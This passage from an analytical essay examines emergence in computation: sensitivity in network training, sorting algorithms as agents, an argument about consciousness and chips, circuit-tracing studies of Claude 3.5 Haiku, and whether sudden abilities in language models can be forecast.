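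"Chaos-like" is a better description than "chaotic", because chaos in the strict sense concerns a system's behaviour over unlimited time, whereas training slows down and stops. The two networks also had almost the same accuracy, 90.0% and 90.12%. The changed bit affected which pictures the network got wrong much more than how many. Summers and Dinneen found similar sensitivity in a small language model of an older type, but they did not test transformers. In models with no hidden layer, changing one bit changed no predictions.

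### Sorting algorithms with unexpected abilities

The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues think that even very simple programs have abilities their code does not contain. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for such abilities in sorting algorithms, short programs that put a list of numbers in order. They chose these programs because every part is visible, so they cannot contain an undiscovered mechanism.

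Normally, a single program moves all the numbers. The researchers instead treated each number as a "cell" that follows its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. In insertion sort, a cell swaps only to the left, and only once the cells on that side are in order. In selection sort, each cell's target position starts at the far left. If the number there is larger, the cell takes that position; otherwise, its target shifts one place to the right.

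Zhang and colleagues also "froze" some cells, so that they could not move even when their rule required it. The lists still ended up nearly sorted, with fewer errors than the ordinary versions of the algorithms made. Sometimes a list became less sorted before it became more sorted, and in bubble and insertion sort this happened more with more frozen cells. The researchers call this delayed gratification and compare it to an animal that moves away from its goal to get round an obstacle.

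When the researchers mixed cells that followed different rules, cells with the same rule tended to gather together during sorting, although no rule depends on which rule a neighbour follows. This result surprised them most. They measured the grouping by the share of neighbouring cells that belonged to the same group, which was 0.5 at the start. For comparison, they ran lists in which both groups followed the same rule.

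| Mixture | Highest share, both groups with the same rule | Highest share, groups with different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as the beginnings of agency and problem-solving that nobody wrote into the algorithms. They think we can be wrong about what a system can do even when we designed every part of it, and that we should test its abilities by experiment.

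The delayed gratification, however, depends on how one measures progress. Zhang and colleagues counted the cells that are smaller than their left neighbour. Here is bubble sort on four numbers, with no frozen cells:

| List | Neighbours in the wrong order | All pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first swap is progress if we count every pair of numbers, though it is a setback by the researchers' measure, which counts only neighbours. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects that pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so every such swap is progress. The same is true of insertion sort, and of both algorithms when some cells are frozen. So in these two algorithms no cell ever has to move away from the goal to reach it. This does not explain why the apparent setbacks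 grow slightly as more cells freeze.

The clustering is real but modest, and differences in speed probably explain it. Selection cells can jump a long way in one swap, so they reach their places early, while the others are still moving one step at a time. Sorting a list took about 1,100 swaps with selection cells, 2,450 with bubble cells and 2,480 with insertion cells. If speed explains the clustering, bubble and insertion cells should cluster least when mixed together, and they did. Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in speed can explain the clustering. They also write that "there is no magic here" and that everything that happens is in some way a consequence of the rules.

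No scholarly reply seems to have appeared, but vladiim's forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* passes on a criticism by the podcaster Brett Hall. Hall argues that once each number follows its own rule, the researchers are studying a simulation of many interacting agents rather than the original algorithm, and that clusters are to be expected in such a simulation. He is right about the change of algorithm, since the researchers wrote the new rules, which are part of the code. His point about clusters is too hasty, because bubble and insertion cells follow different rules yet hardly clustered at all.

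Whether the code "contains" the clustering depends on what "contains" means. No line of the code refers to clusters, just as the formula for Rule 30 doesn't include the fact that its rows begin with 110, but both patterns follow from the rules. The researchers recorded every step of every run and report no swap that didn't follow from a cell's rule, which would have been evidence of strong emergence. Their findings fit weak emergence much better, and they support the researchers' practical advice, because one can know every line of a program and still be surprised by what it does.

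### Consciousness and computer chips

Getting the same answer a thousand times does not prove that only the arithmetic produced it, because an extra cause that acted the same way every time would also give identical answers. To rule out such a cause, someone would have to compare the run with the arithmetic itself, for example by recording every number in a forward pass and having separate machines recalculate each step in isolation. If the whole network had powers that its parts lack, some of the recorded numbers would differ from the recalculated ones.

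Thinking Machines Lab did something a little like this while training a model on its own answers, using one program to generate the answers and another to learn from them. Rounding normally makes the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to each token. When the company made both programs add numbers in the same order, the difference fell to exactly zero. But both programs ran the whole network, so this did not test isolated steps.

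Chip makers do test small steps, and Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, base an argument on this. They call something dynamically relevant to a system if it makes a difference to what the system does over time. A heavy box in the boot of a car is dynamically relevant to how the car takes a corner, but the colour of the seats is not. Their argument is:

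1. Chip makers design and test their chips so that nothing can change the computation, or so that the chip suppresses any such change.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, then something changes that system's computation.
3. AI systems run on these chips.
4. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

In step 1, engineers simulate the design before production to check that its physics will carry out the intended computation, then check that the finished chip does so. This testing is imperfect, but Kleiner and Ludwig expect the errors it misses to be random, whereas the effects of consciousness should be systematic. A believer in strong emergence could object that the engineers do not test the chip as part of a large network, where new powers might appear. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that each processor's output is the next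 one's input, so a system made of verified parts is itself verified. The believer denies that verifying the parts verifies the whole, and only a check on the whole network could settle the dispute.

Step 2 is also open to question. Consciousness might move a few electrons inside a chip without turning a 0 into a 1. Kleiner and Ludwig rule this out by assuming that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. Suppose a chip is conscious and its electrons deviate slightly from what quantum theory predicts, without changing the computation. By the assumption, the chip would still be conscious if its electrons did exactly what the theory predicts, which contradicts the claim that consciousness always makes a difference. The proof is valid, but people who think experience depends on living tissue or on the design of the hardware will reject the assumption.

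The argument also relies on consciousness being dynamically relevant. Kleiner and Ludwig admit that this may be false, but argue that the science of consciousness would make no sense if it were. In a typical experiment, people press a button when they consciously see a picture. If being conscious of the picture made no difference to whether they pressed the button, we could learn nothing about consciousness from the experiment.

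This seems right, but it supports less than their theorem needs. Their formal definition is

the system is conscious ⇒ k_M ≠ k_P

where k_P is the course of events that a physical theory predicts, and k_M is the course that a theory of consciousness predicts for the same physical states. They prove that if the two differ at any level of description, they also differ at the most basic level, which in practice is quantum theory. In this sense, consciousness is dynamically relevant only if conscious brains do things that quantum theory does not predict.

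Pressing the button can depend on consciousness without any departure from physics. On the workspace theory, information that enters the workspace changes what a person does, while every neuron behaves just as physics predicts. Kleiner and Ludwig say that this theory makes consciousness dynamically relevant. It does in the everyday sense of making a difference, but not by their definition. Someone who identifies consciousness with a workspace can therefore accept the theorem and deny that it applies. The theorem does apply to strong emergentists who think that consciousness makes brains depart from physics and that AI systems could be conscious through their computation alone. They have to give up one of these views or show that chips allow such departures.

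### Properties that leave no trace in the output

Reproducible outputs are evidence only against extra causes that change the output. They are not evidence against weak emergence, which does not require any departure from the arithmetic. We have no reason to believe in an extra cause that always pushes towards the result the arithmetic would give, but comparing outputs cannot detect it or rule it out. Such a cause would be like a second stone that hits a window at the same moment as the first.

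An extra cause might also act through a model's random choices. Kleiner and Ludwig accept that if a chip used genuinely random processes, consciousness could influence which outcomes occur, as long as it never changed their overall probabilities. Nobody could detect this by counting outcomes. But they doubt that such a limited influence would fit the systematic effects they expect consciousness to have. This could not happen in a model that runs at a temperature of zero or uses stored random numbers.

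Finally, a network might have a property with no effects at all. If experience were like this, as epiphenomenalists believe, a model could have it or lack it and still give the same thousand answers about Feynman. Experience could still be strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, though not in Wilson's. If the model said it was conscious, that would not help us tell whether it was, because its experience could not be the reason it said so, even if the statement were true.

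## What remains unexplained in large language models

The developers of a large language model know its hardware, its arithmetic and its training objective. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, observe that people still fail to predict many of its abilities from the objective, the training data and the architecture. They call this the black-box problem, but it combines two questions: how much of a finished model's behaviour researchers can explain from its weights, and how well anyone can forecast the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A forecaster has no weights to examine, so a failed forecast is poor evidence about how much researchers could explain with them.

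### Tracing one answer

A single unit in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of which units affect which would be very hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs with more readable parts. These parts, called features, number in the millions, but only about a hundred are active at each token. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. At layer ℓ the imitation computes

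a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the layer's input, a_ℓ is the activity of its features, and W and D are weight matrices. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The output ŷ_ℓ approximates the MLP's true output y_ℓ using features from all layers up to ℓ. Training penalises both the difference between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ and the activity of the features, which keeps most of them inactive. The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs replaced by these features.

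The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add back what it missed, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, as an error term. They also keep attention as it was in the original run. The adjusted replacement gives the same output as the original, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

The result is an attribution graph, in which arrows connect the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a connection weight. In a made-up example, a Dallas feature with activity 2 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2 to a Texas feature. If the word "state" contributes another 0.5 and an error term 0.3, the Texas feature receives 2.0, of which 15% comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret. A full graph may have millions of arrows,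 so the researchers remove the parts that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities. The paper's attribution graph contained both routes. Dallas features activated Texas features, "capital" features activated features for naming a capital, and together these promoted "Austin". Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin".

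The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led it to give answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had represented Texas but not used that representation, the answer should have stayed the same.

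Some tests of this kind are less informative than they look, because the researchers hold the activity of earlier layers at chosen values while they intervene. This guarantees that certain effects in those layers agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output.

### About a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find the share difficult to quantify. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 35% and cites the two 2025 papers for it. The lower figure is safer because it comes from the people who did the tracing, but it depends on which prompts they chose and what satisfied them. Lindsey and colleagues also believe that in their successful cases they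 found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Other percentages in this literature measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 25% | Prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 50% | Test prompts on which the best replacement for a small 18-layer model, without error terms, chose the same next token as the original, according to Ameisen and colleagues |
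| 60–80% | Variation in a behaviour that a circuit typically explains, according to Barez and colleagues |

The 50% figure comes from a test that used only prompts on which the 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident, so it excluded the easiest tokens. None of the three figures measures how much of a large model people understand, and nobody has a way to measure that.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The calculated influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature. They also disturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for a single step than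 for a long chain of steps.

### What the graphs leave out

Error terms affect other parts of the graph, but nothing in the graph explains them. In one test, researchers used scrambled spelling to ask a model for password-stealing software, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Such prompts differ from most of the text the imitation was trained on, so the method may be least reliable in the unusual cases people most want explained.

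The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, without explaining how they are computed. When asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, the model correctly answered "B". The graph attributes this answer to a feature that marks B as the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right date, because that step happens in the computation of the attention patterns.

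A feature can also affect a model's behaviour by being inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which seem to be active by default, and familiar names suppress them. A graph of active features omits this suppression. The researchers found it only by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

When researchers can't find a mechanism in a language model, they can't always tell whether they missed it or it doesn't exist. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" led it to write a different line that ended in "habit", which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their 30 million features might not include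 the planned words in the other poems, or Claude might not have planned those poems at all.

Long answers are harder still to explain, because each graph covers only one token. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand the overall picture of a graph in one to two hours. At that rate, the graphs for a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or roughly six months to a year of full-time work. Most of the graphs would probably reveal little, and even the complete set would not explain why the answer took one course rather than another. The J-space experiments used a newer model, but they don't trace every step from question to answer either.

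Part of the difficulty is a shortage of money and labour. According to Barez and colleagues, training the replacement for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on graphics processors, and they consider the largest models out of reach for now. When Anthropic released circuit-tracing tools, it also published graphs that its staff had not yet analysed.

### If the remainder shrinks, or doesn't

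An error term is the difference between what a model computes and what its imitation computes, so anyone with both can calculate it, although nobody can interpret it. Adding the error terms to the imitation reproduces the model's output exactly. The error terms are therefore a part of the computation that has no readable description, not a gap in the causes of the output.

If a later method gave insight into three-quarters of the same prompts, judged by the same standard, most of today's failures would turn out to have resulted from limits of time, money and skill. The remaining quarter might still be different in kind, perhaps because the easy cases had been explained first. Ameisen and colleagues already see diminishing returns from adding features.

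The unexplained remainder can also shrink without anyone understanding the model better. An imitation with enough features might match the model almost perfectly and be as hard to read as the weights. The length of the explanation therefore has to count too, as it does in ARC's surprise accounting. The opposite danger is that the imitation is simpler than the model. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", an older kind of imitation, in which features write only to their own layer, gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A newer kind collapsed the whole chain into features in the first layer. If a model really strengthens the idea of Copenhagen layer by layer, the shorter account is easier to follow but less faithful.

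Explanations that seemed complete can also turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, such as modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues found both incomplete. Progress of this kind temporarily increases how much is known to be unexplained.

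If the unexplained remainder stayed the same size after decades of work, the reason would be harder to identify. Features might be the wrong units, as ordinary waves were the wrong tool for modular multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues call the notion of a feature fuzzy and doubt that their kind of replacement model is the best long-term choice. Much of the remainder might also consist of arbitrary facts with no short explanation, or of concepts that people cannot grasp. Hewitt and colleagues (cited in Barez et al.) suggest that some of a network's computations may have no faithful description in human language.

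Different evidence would support each of these possibilities. If the problem is the choice of units, a different method should make the same weights readable. If the unexplained part consists of arbitrary facts, the errors should be concentrated on things like names and dates. If it involves concepts beyond human understanding, there should again be an account that machines can use but people cannot learn. All three limits would be epistemic. The unexplained part belongs to the model's arithmetic, so even if it persists, it would not point to an extra cause. The lack of a good explanation is also not enough to show that there is no fact about how the model works.

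The strongest evidence for pessimism so far is the size of the explanations. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was how complex the model's responses are, even in simple contexts. A faithful description apparently needs an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This could be a serious obstacle for human readers, but the finding concerns the descriptions people have tried, and a better vocabulary might shorten them.

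### What "ontological obstacles" means

Pafla and colleagues argue that looking inside large models runs into "ontological obstacles", which sounds like a claim that the limit is metaphysical. They use "ontological" for questions about what objects and categories there are and where these come from. They first argue that a piece of wood and metal counts as a hammer because of what people can do with it, which no list of its parts captures.

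One obstacle is that researchers supply the categories. The graphs became readable only after people named the features and sorted them by hand into groups such as "Texas". The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith warns of inscription errors, in which someone imposes assumptions on a system and then reads them back as if they were discoveries. Pafla and colleagues think interpretability researchers risk making this error.

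The label "Texas" hides detail that may matter on another prompt, since one of the features it covers responds to text about law and government in Texas. But the researchers chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions. Replacing those particular features makes the model say "Sacramento". The swap could have failed, and its result doesn't depend on people having chosen the word "Texas". Experiments can test whether a category fits a model, and if people can't find one that fits, the limit is epistemic.

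The other obstacle, in their view, is that shared activity creates the things people want explained. Their example is a clinic that uses points to decide which patients with chest pain need urgent review. It adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause outside the heart. Two points are enough for urgent review. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result brings the total to 2.5. Everyone can see what the result changed and can dispute the rule.

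The clinic then tries a chatbot. A doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The answer is fluent, but the staff can't use it to predict or check the next decision. Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable when it gives people stable ways to test and correct it as they work. They limit this criticism to open-ended chatbots and accept that large models with added, editable records might do better.

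This is a sensible standard for software in a clinic, but it does not make the chatbot's behaviour indeterminate. Someone could change the troponin entry, keep everything else the same, including the random numbers, and run the model again. The effect of the change for that patient is a definite fact, but the staff lack a simple rule that also holds for the next patient. Whether an account of the model would explain anything to these nurses depends on the nurses and their work as well as on the weights. This obstacle resembles limit (d2), but it concerns the usefulness of an explanation, since the cause of the output is already settled.

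Pafla and colleagues also see a basic conflict between performance, which comes from structure spread over very many dimensions, and explanation, which needs a few stable factors. The modular addition network is a small counterexample, since a few directions were enough to describe a method spread over hundreds of units. Large models may not have such simple descriptions, but their many dimensions alone do not rule them out.

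### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small language models do little better than chance, while models above a certain size do well. They called such abilities emergent. They used the word to describe how test scores change with model size, and this use implies neither Bedau's weak emergence nor strong emergence.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a task has ten-digit answers, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. Here are four imaginary models of increasing size:

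| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

The share of digits the models get right rises by the same amount each time. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero, the second very probably would too, the third would get about three answers right and the fourth about 35. Someone who saw only the scores for whole answers would think the ability had appeared suddenly, but they could have predicted it by counting correct digits.

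Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in language models' abilities but not all, because researchers have also found abrupt changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some abilities start to improve only when a model's training loss falls below a threshold, even on metrics that give partial credit. Such a threshold is a better guide to when an ability will appear than size alone, since models of different sizes can reach the same loss. It doesn't help much in predicting an ability that no model has yet shown, because nobody knows where its threshold lies.

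It is also hard to say when language models gained an ability if people disagree about what counts as having it. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests of whether models can keep track of other people's false beliefs. In one, a person finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to say what the person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 often passed the standard version, but Tomer Ullman found that it failed when he made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later showed that many such errors disappear if the prompt explains what a transparent bag lets someone see. Which models seem to have the ability therefore depends on the version of the test.

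### Forecasting from inside a training run

Training loss usually falls smoothly, which makes it fairly easy to extrapolate. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that this smooth decline may come from many separate skills, each learned abruptly. If a thousand skills each contributed a thousandth of the improvement and arrived at different times, the total would look smooth. A forecaster could then predict the loss correctly without knowing which skill the model would learn next.

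In 2026, Kangaslahti and colleagues described a method that sorts individual examples by how the loss on each changes during training. Barez and colleagues report that it finds groups of examples that a model learns abruptly, at identifiable times, even when the overall loss shows no sign of a change. Researchers don't have to name the skill in advance, but they do need a record of the training run, so the method can date past jumps more easily than it can predict future ones.

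Changes inside a model may give earlier warning of a new ability than test scores do. In grokking, the general method grew before the test score rose. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) similarly found that circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, before it rapidly improved. In earlier work on grammar, Chen and colleagues found that a pattern of attention appeared before the related ability, and that suppressing the pattern delayed the ability. This delay is good evidence that the pattern helped cause the ability.

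A warning of this kind requires knowing which internal change to watch. A model's internals may also change gradually even when its score jumps. Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) developed a copying skill gradually, and that their combined effect produced a sharp jump. Someone monitoring a single head would have seen only gradual change.

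Predicting when a model will acquire an ability is more promising when a training run is repeated. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that representations form at largely consistent times across different random starts, so developers who have trained one model may be able to say roughly when a second one of the same design and size will acquire a given ability. Barez and colleagues warn that existing studies have not shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to large-scale training, and applying them to a larger model would require further extrapolation.

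### What a failed forecast leaves open

Exclusive or provides a small example of a forecast that fails. A network with one hidden unit can get at most three of the four cases right, however long it trains. Its output depends on a single weighted sum of the two inputs, so a cutoff on the output can only divide the cases with a straight line. When the four cases are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A network with two hidden units can get all four right, as the one in the first section does.

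A forecaster who had seen only networks with one unit would have had no successful examples to extrapolate from. The ability would have seemed to appear suddenly when the network got slightly larger. But anyone with the nine numbers of the two-unit network could work out all its answers in a minute or two.

Forecasts of a larger language model's behaviour start from evidence about smaller models, such as their sizes, training losses and test scores. This evidence neither includes nor determines the larger model's weights, which are the starting point for deriving its behaviour. Once the larger model exists, running it settles its score on three-digit addition, whether or not anyone expected the result.

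If language models behave like Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, a developer might be able to predict a model's overall score quite well but not which questions it will answer correctly.
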